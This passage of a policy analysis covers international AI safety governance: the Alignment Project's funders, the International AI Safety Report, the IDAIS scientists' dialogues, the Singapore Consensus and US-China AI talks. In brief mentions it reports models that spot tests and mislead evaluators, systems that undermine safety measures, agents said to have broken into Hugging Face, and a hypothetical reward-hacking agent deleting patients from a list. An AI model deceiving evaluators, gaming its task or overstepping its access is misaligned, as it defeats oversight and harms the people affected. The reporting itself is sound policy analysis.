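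Yoshua Bengio's organisation, LawZero, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The researchers train the checking part to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone in pursuit of a goal.

*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) names four Canadian projects. In one, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is studying failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, a test of 10,000 requests will miss it about 99% of the time. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would still produce about 100 such answers daily.

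It is too early to judge the fund's scientific results, but its second round has not opened as promised. In February the British government said the round would open in the summer. By August, UK AISI said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Who pays

The announcements give a total but say little about what each partner contributes.

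| Partner | Kind of funder | Stated contribution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model developer | £5.6 million |
| AWS | Part of a model developer | Up to £5 million in computing credits |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | Model developers | No figure given |
| Canada, through the research organisation CIFAR | Mainly public | Up to C$1 million |
| AISI and two other British public funders | Public | No figure given |
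| Australia's institute | Public | No figure given |
| Charities and private investors | Private | No figure given |

Companies that develop models supply at least a fifth of the money, and quite possibly more than a third. OpenAI's grant alone is about 21% of the £27 million. If that total includes all the AWS credits, OpenAI and AWS together provide £10.6 million, or 39%. If the credits are additional, the two companies' share is about 33% of £32 million. Contributions from Anthropic and Microsoft would raise these figures.

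OpenAI's grant leaves 79% of the total, and other private funders paid part of that, so the governments' share must be below 79%. A more exact figure would require knowing the size of the British contribution. Canada's is roughly 2% of the total. OpenAI supplied almost half of the latest increase, which added £12 million in February.

The partners have not fully pooled this money either, since Canada's contribution funds only Canadian research (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). The four Canadian projects receive C$165,000 each for one year, a total of C$660,000. The remaining C$340,000 would fund a second year for only two of them.

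### The conflict of interest

It is reasonable to worry when companies help pay for research into the dangers of their own products. Even if they never order anyone to change a result, researchers who hope for another grant may avoid embarrassing questions, and a funder can favour proposals that suit its plans. Zico Kolter, one of the fund's advisers, also sits on OpenAI's board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Bengio is also an adviser, and his own organisation received a grant. There is no evidence that either man influenced a decision from which he benefited, but both connections call for clear rules.

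The fund's existing rules leave room for funders to influence research. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Limits on publication depend on the project and who funds it. The second rule is more worrying, because a company that could delay an unwelcome paper would have power over the publication of results as well as the choice of topic.

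OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's grant does not influence which projects are selected and only pays for more projects that reviewers have already approved. That is plausible, because OpenAI announced its support months after the deadline for full applications. The same defence doesn't work for Anthropic, which was a partner from the start.

Defenders of company funding can also argue that the companies hold the models and computing power that alignment researchers need. This is a good reason to accept computing credits and access to models, because an academic can't study how a large model misbehaves by running a small one on a laptop.

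It is a much weaker reason to accept cash. OpenAI itself recommends independent work on conceptual and theoretical questions, where company laboratories have less advantage, and much of that work needs little computing power. OpenAI's £5.6 million is less than 2% of the £360 million reported for AISI, so the British government could have found the money elsewhere. A better argument for taking it is that companies should help pay for the risks they create, but a compulsory levy would achieve that without letting them choose which research to support.

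AISI must also protect its own independence, because it tests models from companies that support its fund. Their support has not given AISI reliable access to their models. Anthropic has backed the fund from the beginning but reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. AISI could address most of the concern about its independence by keeping model developers out of the scoring, publishing who pays for each project, and restricting publication only for security reasons.

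## The International AI Safety Report

Besides leading the Alignment Project, AISI supplies most of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, a recurring review of the scientific evidence on the most capable AI models. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Governments requested the review at the Bletchley summit. Unlike most summit promises, it was delivered on time, but it is much harder to show that any government has acted on it.

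### A task with a deadline

The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a chair's statement from Bletchley, records that 29 countries and the European Union agreed to support a review of frontier AI. That was one more country than had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the time. The review was to summarize existing research, without new experiments or policy recommendations. Britain commissioned Bengio, offered to run the secretariat and promised publication before the next summit.

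The task was easier to carry out than most summit promises because it had one product, one deadline and one person in charge. An interim edition came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The team planned the full edition for the last quarter of 2024 and published it in January 2025, a few weeks late but before the Paris summit.

Participants at the Bletchley summit did not promise a permanent body. The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) covered only a first report in two versions, and under them the secretariat was to look into options for continuing after 2024. The team then published two short updates in October and November 2025 and a second full edition on 3 February 2026. The series still has no basis in treaty or statute. If Britain stopped running the secretariat, another government or institute would have to take over.

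### Who writes and who decides

Governments take part mainly by nominating members of an Expert Advisory Panel. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit could name one person, and the EU, the United Nations and later the OECD each have a seat as well. Some countries chose scientists, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, others chose officials, and Japan chose a Sony executive.

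Bengio appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and the secretariat advises him on the choice of writers. Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French institute Inria led the more than 30 people who produced the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read the early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then read the combined text. Eighteen companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so developers could comment on passages about their own products. The writers decided which comments to accept.

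Bengio makes the final decisions on the report's scope, authors and text. When panel members disagree, he and the secretariat look for wording that all of them can accept, and if that fails, he decides. A member who still objects can ask for a footnote or an entry in an appendix, and the interim edition has a section headed "Differing views".

The 2024 rules don't specify who funds the report. Britain evidently bears much of the cost, since it owns the copyright and AISI provides nine of the fourteen secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition. The other five work at Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. In his foreword to the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) stressed that the British government had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence". AISI is still in an awkward position, because its own research is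 part of the evidence the writers assess.

The UK government said the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had inspired the rules. The most important difference is that government delegates must approve each IPCC summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, although scientists write the reports. The scientists attend to make sure the wording still fits the evidence, but a single delegation can hold up a sentence until the others find wording it will accept. In 2014, for instance, some graphs grouped emissions by countries' income, and delegates removed them from one summary, although they stayed in the full report.

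Line-by-line approval is slow and can weaken a text, but governments can't easily disown a summary that their own delegates approved. Bengio's panel only gives advice, so governments can't veto its findings and haven't agreed to them. The 30 countries that press releases describe as backing the report only nominated somebody to comment on it. The interim edition took six months to produce, which would hardly have been possible if 30 governments had negotiated each sentence.

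One possible compromise comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), which proposes a similar body at the United Nations. An advisory council could change the wording if two-thirds of its members approved each amendment. The council would also approve the final text, by consensus if possible and otherwise by the same majority. No single member could block a sentence, but two-thirds of the members could still delete one they found inconvenient.

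### How the assessment of biological risk changed

The danger that AI could help someone make a biological weapon shows how the authors revised a finding as evidence came in.

| Edition | Experts | Countries on the panel | Main point on biological weapons or safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | 30, with the US | Attacks with AI's help "could emerge"; researchers dispute how likely they are |
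| First full edition, January 2025 | 96 | 30, with the US | AI lowers some barriers; the real-world effect is unclear |
| First update, October 2025 | – | 30 | Developers have added safeguards as a precaution |
| Second update, November 2025 | – | – | Safeguards are better, but their effect is often uncertain |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | Over 100 | 29, without the US | Models match or beat experts on many tests; the effect on actual attacks is still uncertain |

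The interim report of May 2024 listed biological attacks, alongside hacking and loss of control, as dangers that might appear when models improved. Eight months later, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cited "growing evidence" that AI was lowering some barriers to weapons development for both novices and experts. In the meantime, language models had improved greatly on tests of relevant expertise. But the report could not establish what this meant in practice, because much of the evidence is secret and the most direct experiments are too dangerous to allow.

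During 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards, because their tests could not rule out that it would help a beginner make such a weapon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported the change that October in *International AI Safety Report 2025* and called it precautionary. The developers acted because they no longer had evidence that their models were safe, although they had not shown that the models were dangerous. A month later Bengio (2025) warned in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that it was often uncertain how well current measures prevented harm.

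The February 2026 edition draws on three main kinds of evidence, one of which is tests of knowledge. In a virology study, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at finding out why a laboratory procedure had gone wrong. This is worrying because people usually learn such skills through years of practical work and can't look them up.

Uplift studies test more directly whether a model would help someone acquire a weapon, by comparing people who have a model's help with people who have only the internet. Earlier studies found little or no benefit. In a newer study by Anthropic, a model without safeguards substantially helped people with planning tasks that stood in for acquiring a weapon. Bengio and colleagues still want larger studies. Researchers must often use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, because a realistic experiment could break the law or a weapons treaty.

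The remaining evidence concerns specialised tools trained on biological data. Researchers used one to design a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. In a survey of the best-performing tools, 23% had a high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

The change in the assessment between 2024 and 2026 is well supported with regard to knowledge, but the case that attacks have become more likely is much weaker. A beginner who gets excellent advice from a model still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and do difficult work by hand. The International AI Safety Report treats these two claims separately, which makes it more useful to a minister than a single score would be.

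The International AI Safety Report revised another finding even faster. In October 2025 it described a few laboratory studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and misled the evaluators. By February 2026 it said that models were more commonly able to tell a test from real use, so testers might miss a dangerous ability before release. This also weakens confidence in the biological tests, which developers rely on when deciding on safeguards.

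### The missing American name

The countries listed for the 2026 panel are the same as in the interim edition, except that the United States is missing. In July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page still listed Abby Warren, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the American nominee. Bengio said the American government commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version. It gave no public reason.

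About two weeks later the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, so it was not refusing every international text on AI. The declaration dealt largely with access and growth, whereas the International AI Safety Report spent more than 200 pages chiefly on risk. The administration's hostility to global AI governance may also have played a part. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity". But a scientific review that contains no rules is hardly global governance, so this hostility doesn't fully explain the decision.

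China kept its seat on the panel, but the United States no longer has one. The American absence probably did little harm to the report's content, because researchers at Stanford, MIT, Harvard and Princeton still wrote or advised, and the leading American developers reviewed the draft. The more serious loss is that the American government no longer has anyone to promote the findings at home, as panel members are supposed to do.

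### Citation and influence

Governments have publicly promoted the report. The British and Indian technology ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) announced that the findings would inform the New Delhi summit. The Australian government republished the edition on its website, in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), and named its Australian contributors.

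None of this shows that the report changed an official's decision. Neither the forewords nor the Australian page names a minister or regulator who changed a rule, a budget or a test and cited the report as a reason. The New Delhi summit is evidence against such influence, because governments endorsed a declaration with only voluntary guidelines on safety two weeks after Bengio's team had described growing risks.

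The report also did not necessarily cause the company actions it describes. Developers strengthened their biological safeguards after their own tests, and the October update recorded this later. The 2026 edition counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but the deadline in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments better explains why several of them did so.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may choose the wrong measures, while one that waits for proof may act too late. The best evidence of the International AI Safety Report's influence is that the UN's scientific panel on AI put almost the same problem at the centre of its own first report in July 2026. But Bengio co-chairs that panel, so he may have brought the idea with him.

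Bengio claims little more than this. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview published when the second edition came out, he did not expect a treaty from the New Delhi summit but said that "international coordination can be informal" and that summits help. A shared source of facts could well make informal talks easier. An official from a small institute can arrive at a meeting with the same summary as a British or Chinese colleague, even without a team to read the literature. That would be a benefit, though hardly anyone outside the meeting could observe it.

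### Objections and replies

A chair who picks the authors and settles the wording can produce a text that reflects his own opinions, and Bengio is well known for his warnings about catastrophic risk. To counter this, the rules require authors with a range of views and openness about contributors' interests. The 2026 team included Sayash Kapoor as a writer and Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser, two Princeton researchers who have long argued that people exaggerate what AI can do. The text on loss of control also notes that some experts find such scenarios implausible and that current systems lack the necessary abilities. These are good signs, but readers can't tell which criticisms the writers rejected. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' answers. Bengio's rules don't require this, though the practice would be easy to adopt.

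*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a system-safety response to the report's first full edition, criticises its focus on technical fixes. System-safety engineers treat an accident as the product of a whole organisation, including its managers, incentives and procedures. On this view, a reliable model isn't necessarily safe. A hospital could install a chatbot that answers nearly every question correctly and still harm patients by dismissing the nurses who caught its remaining mistakes. The paper does acknowledge that the report discusses commercial pressure and the gap between what companies and governments know.

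The second edition covers these points more fully, with sections on institutional problems, incident reporting and society's ability to recover from attacks. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI. It is about 220 pages long, down from almost 300 in the first edition.

The International AI Safety Report still gives no recommendations, because the governments at Bletchley ruled them out. On biological tools, for example, it explains that open access helps both medical research and possible attackers, then leaves policymakers to choose between restriction and support. This may frustrate ministers, but a panel that included China, India and Saudi Arabia would have had trouble agreeing on regulation, and the attempt might have driven some of them away. National institutes are better placed to turn the evidence into advice, since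 each knows its own country's laws and hospitals.

Bengio's team accepts the objection that a yearly report is too slow. In the foreword to the October 2025 update, Bengio wrote that they were publishing between editions because important changes can happen within months or even weeks.

The updates only partly solve the problem. The second edition covers research published before December 2025, so it includes neither AISI's evaluation of Mythos in April 2026 nor the break-in at Hugging Face in July. A minister who relied on the February text in August would have missed some of the most relevant evidence. The break-in doesn't refute the report's judgement on loss of control, defined there as a situation where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A panel of a hundred experts is unlikely to publish as quickly as AISI did on Mythos, but a broad review is more useful for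 judging, some months later, which of the alarming results have held up.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific body in 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel released its first report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* says the report informed that meeting.

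Bengio's International AI Safety Report already existed when the UN panel began work. The report narrowed its scope, partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work, and now refers readers to the panel for wider social questions.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Chair's statement at Bletchley, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Leadership | Bengio | Bengio and Ressa |
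| Political base | Countries invited to Bletchley, now without the US, and three international organisations | All UN member states |
| Scope | Risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI | Seven areas, including health, education, human rights, culture and child safety as well as security |

The division of labour is sensible, but the two bodies' topics overlap. The UN panel also covers the progress of AI science, security, and the management and reliability of AI systems, which are the core of the safety report. The safety report has sections on jobs and human autonomy, which fall within the UN panel's remit. Some of the same people work on both, since Mila provides staff for the safety report's secretariat and several members of the Mila community also contributed to the UN panel's work. Two groups are therefore reading much of the same research for mostly the same governments.

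Some duplication between the safety report and the UN's review is worthwhile. More than 160 UN members have no seat on the safety report's panel, and they have better reason to trust a body that the General Assembly created than one that Britain runs. The safety report can go into more technical detail, and a dispute at the United Nations would not stop it. Merging the two would save the experts' time, but UN disputes could then disrupt the whole review.

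The shared chair is a more serious weakness than the repetition. When the UN panel released its report, Bengio warned of deceptive behaviour by AI and said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Both points also appear in some form in the safety report. A government that gets the same warning from both sources should not count it as two independent opinions.

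## Scientists' meetings held alongside official summits

Bengio, who chairs both scientific reviews, also helped start the best-known series of unofficial meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists. The scientists' proposals have become more practical since 2023. But the American and Chinese governments held no formal talks on AI risks for about two years while the scientists kept meeting, so contact between experts was not enough to bring officials together.

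### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Bengio convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 with fellow Turing Award winner Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. They wanted to agree on the risks of advanced AI and inform talks between governments, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), published by FAR.AI, the research organisation that ran the meeting. The series now belongs to the Safe AI Forum, which started inside FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, as FAR.AI explains in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

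The people in this table signed the statements or took part in the meetings. The first four rows come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, and the last from an account by Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

| Meeting | From China | From elsewhere | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng | Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark | Coordinated action on safety research and governance |
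| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Yao, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, Zhipu AI's head Zhang Peng | Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton | Red lines that no AI system may cross |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Fu Ying | Bengio, Russell, former Irish president Mary Robinson | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Yao, Fu Ying, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Hinton, Russell, Sam Bowman of Anthropic | Red lines that outsiders can verify; systems designed to be safe from the start |
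| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Bengio, Russell | Joint prevention of cyber and biological attacks by non-state groups |

In their first statement, the scientists already called on governments to register models above a certain level of capability, and on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Russell went further, saying that if developers could not show that their approach was safe, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop". He is quoted in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by his own research centre, CHAI.

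In Beijing the scientists said that nobody should develop AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human direction, seek power, deceive their creators, help to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. These limits were clearer than a general warning, but the scientists left open who would decide whether a system had exceeded them.

The Venice meeting was mostly about enforcement, according to IT-Online. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposed that developers demonstrate to their national authorities that a system would not cross the red lines, so the authorities would not have to prove that it was dangerous. Countries could also make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. The scientists also wanted states to encourage safety institutes, according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*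 (2024), though ten governments and the EU had praised such institutes in Seoul four months earlier.

By the time of the Shanghai meeting, the scientists had evidence that some systems had both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. They again asked for red lines, this time with an international body to coordinate standards and check compliance.

The London statement comes closest to a work plan. On cyberattacks, the scientists asked governments and developers to agree on levels of capability that would trigger testing and, where necessary, a delayed release. They wanted these levels set in a legal compact because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. Trusted defenders would get a powerful model early so that they could repair weaknesses before attackers had access to the model. On biology, the scientists asked for compulsory screening of synthetic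 DNA orders, so that suppliers would notice customers trying to buy parts of a dangerous virus. They also proposed filtering hazardous biological knowledge out of the data used to train open-weight models, since anyone can download a copy and remove safeguards added after training.

The proposals became more specific partly because the subject became narrower. Terrorists and criminals threaten both the United States and China, so both governments can oppose them without accusing each other, whereas a ban on self-improving AI would restrict their own leading companies. In London the scientists mentioned loss of control mainly to say that cyberattacks should serve as a warning of it. The narrower focus probably made their statement easier for officials to accept, but it set aside the hardest of the Beijing demands. Three months after the London meeting, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face,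 crossing part of one red line.

### Traces in official and company policy

Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped to found the dialogues, has made the strongest claim for their influence. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes him as saying that many governments, "including China", had used the statements as a source when writing policies and regulations, but he did not name a policy. The scientists certainly had access to senior officials, at least in China, where they met them after the talks in Beijing and Shanghai. IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the red lines, though polite enthusiasm from a host is weak evidence of influence.

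The Beijing statement may have influenced one company. Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI signed it in March 2024, and two months later Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Both texts use the idea of a limit that a developer must not cross. But three American developers had already written such limits into their policies, so Zhipu could have got the idea from them. Zhipu was also not among the twelve companies that had a safety framework around the time of the Paris summit.

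In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds large models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a risk framework with "red lines" for intolerable dangers and "yellow lines" for early warnings. The heads of both organisations took part in the Shanghai dialogue that month. The framework is voluntary, but it means at least one developer is using the dialogues' central idea of red lines.

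President Trump's executive order of June 2026 also resembles part of the London statement, since it includes a hacking threshold and early access for trusted partners. However, its review is voluntary, and American officials had a much nearer example to copy than a scientists' meeting in London, because Anthropic had already kept Mythos from general release in April.

Chinese leaders have used similar language without adopting the specific demands. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American research group that warns of human extinction from AI, includes a wish for people to be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". It also quotes Premier Li Qiang's call in July 2025 for a global governance framework with broad consensus. Neither statement sets a rule that companies would have to follow. Dong Ting of Tsinghua was sceptical about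 this kind of agreement in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025). Dong wrote that experts identify the same risks at conference after conference, and that the apparent consensus "masks a profound paradox".

### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on which AI safety research mattered most. Many of the relevant researchers were already in the city that week for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) combines the International AI Safety Report with research plans from AISI, NIST, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several academic groups. Participants commented in person and in writing over several rounds, and the final text includes the points that had broad support.

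The Singaporean government organised the exchange, so it was less independent than the IDAIS meetings. Because all four IDAIS founders sat on the steering committee for the 2026 edition, the agreement between the two projects is less significant than it looks.

The participants divided the research into three areas. Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to manage its waiting list:

- Risk assessment asks what could go wrong and how badly. Researchers might test whether a hostile email can make the agent reveal patients' records. The report also highlights uplift studies, according to The Decoder.
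- Development covers how to define the agent's task, build it and check that it does what its designers intended. If they tell it only to shorten the list, it may delete patients from it. Specialists call this reward hacking, because the system satisfies the instruction in a way that defeats its purpose.
- Control begins once the agent is working. Staff need to notice when it behaves strangely, step in and switch it off, even if it is capable enough to hide what it is doing.

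Companies and governments that compete to build better AI can still have reason to share safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) argues that research on managing risks is often in everyone's interest, at least where it does not touch sensitive intellectual property. A dangerous open-weight model can spread across borders, and nobody can recall it, so an American company gains if a Chinese rival learns to filter information about biological hazards out of its training data, and it gives up little by explaining how.

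This argument is convincing for some kinds of research and doubtful for others. A method for checking whether a developer has kept a promise helps both sides trust each other without making either side's model smarter. Ben Bucknall and colleagues, whose work the 2026 edition draws on, had identified such verification methods and shared protocols as suitable areas for rivals to work on together. But a good test of hacking ability can also be used to train a hacker. Reliability is an even harder case. Casper and Mindermann call unreliability a leading obstacle to the use of AI agents, so a company that solved the problem first could sell more agents than its rivals and would have a strong reason to keep the solution to itself.

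The most visible result of the first consensus is a second edition, published in July 2026 after researchers met again in Singapore on 18 and 19 May. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Casper and Mindermann added a fourth area, society's ability to withstand attacks and failures, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone would not be enough. They also published a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions it needs for its task. Rules like this are fairly easy to apply, but the researchers still know little about the safety of large groups of interacting agents.

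*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. AISI, the EU AI Office, the Japanese and South Korean institutes, and CAICT, a Chinese state research academy, each had at least one contributor, but CAISI had none. All the contributors wrote in a personal capacity.

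No government or company is publicly known to have moved money into a research area because of either edition. Although it is about research priorities, the second edition concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

### A Chinese association outside the Network

China had no public body that foreign safety institutes could easily treat as a counterpart. In February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris summit, a group of Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a solution. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. Several people associated with it, such as Fu Ying and Yao, already attended IDAIS regularly.

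CnAISDA is a coalition of existing organisations, which do the technical work. France's INESIA also links existing bodies, but the French government created it and can speak through it. CnAISDA's position is less clear, because some of its members belong to the state, yet it has no known power to test a model on the government's behalf or commit China to an agreement. It mainly represents Chinese safety research abroad. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to *Special Edition*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. The head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

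The association is outside the Network partly for formal reasons. The Network grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent, which China did not sign, and its members are governments or their institutes. Politics would probably keep the association out even if it became a state body. CAISI's mission includes assessing "adversary" AI systems, and it takes part in the Network partly to counter authoritarian influence. It is hard to imagine CAISI sharing test methods with Chinese colleagues.

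American and British institutes test Chinese open-weight models, but because China is excluded, the Network has no Chinese team that can explain how a developer built its safeguards or pass on a warning to that developer. Collaboration in Singapore partly fills this gap, since staff from CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory worked there with people from four Network members besides Singapore. In July 2026 China also launched its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

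### Side meetings in February 2026

AI Safety Connect was the largest documented safety meeting held alongside the New Delhi summit. About 250 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended on 18 February 2026, according to Asianet Newsable. The organisers held nine panels and demonstrated tools for testing models. Dick Schoof, the Dutch prime minister, told the audience that middle powers were "not powerless spectators", and Lucilla Sioli, who directs the EU AI Office, said that 27 companies had signed up to the EU's voluntary codes of practice. After the main day, the organisers held a session on industry and a panel for ministers.

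Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder, said the word "safety" kept disappearing from the titles of such conversations and that he wanted to put it back on the agenda. The event served that purpose, but apparently did not lead to a joint statement, a fund or a research project. Its organisers hold regular meetings at AI summits and at the UN General Assembly, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). They may therefore care more about keeping people in touch than about any single text. Hodes and his co-founder, Nicolas Miailhe, contributed to the Singapore Consensus three months later. Contacts of this kind can lead to further work, but the two men would probably have been invited to Singapore without the New Delhi event.

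A smaller meeting in Paris the same month did produce a text. The Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit, and CeSIA, the safety group that later criticised the Paris Call, held a round table alongside the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They then consulted researchers and funders in ten countries and published a white paper in July. Paris Peace Forum (2026) examines who pays for research that anticipates misuse of AI, and concludes that current funding falls short. This finding is more useful than another general warning, but it doesn't provide the missing money. The only new funding for comparable safety work announced around the New Delhi summit was the British government's expansion of the Alignment Project, which ministers and companies had arranged without a side meeting.

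### The official dialogue between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials first met formally to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed on the talks the previous November. The meeting produced no decision or joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Later that year the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, and then the formal talks lapsed.

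The United States and China resumed talks on AI in steps during 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May, before the September summit. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). American Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to start within four to eight weeks, but it took about four months. In September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. Roytburg reports that the American side proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

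Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to set up a communication channel for such incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also confirmed the dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and expected the next exchange by November.

A channel between the United States and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power station during a badly contained test, Chinese officials might think that the American government had ordered an attack. They could learn from a quick call what had happened and how to stop it, if somebody trustworthy answered. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked what counts as an incident and "who sits at each end". Neither government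 has publicly settled those questions.

Bessent said before the next summit that the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. That would have brought the dialogue into the safety institutes' field. But when the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent emphasised a military result. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the leaders agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

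This extends the nuclear understanding of 2024 to other weapons, and it would matter if armed forces followed it. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), says Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not explained which operations are major, how either side would check, or how much a human must do. The last of these matters because an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in ten seconds is involved but has little control.

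According to the Chinese account, the two countries would also cooperate more on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November or the leaders' conversation took its place. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. So far the dialogue has produced a planned channel and an oral understanding. Neither government has announced a joint test, a list of contacts or an exchange of test results.

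### Did the experts bring the governments together?

The first argument for the scientists' influence is that some people are active in both scientific and official circles. Fu Ying signed three IDAIS statements, and in February 2026 she urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. A month earlier, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in Davos for the official dialogue to resume. Both examples come from *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, another issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. Concordia AI has a stake in the question, since its founder signed the 2025 IDAIS statement and helped steer the Singapore Consensus.

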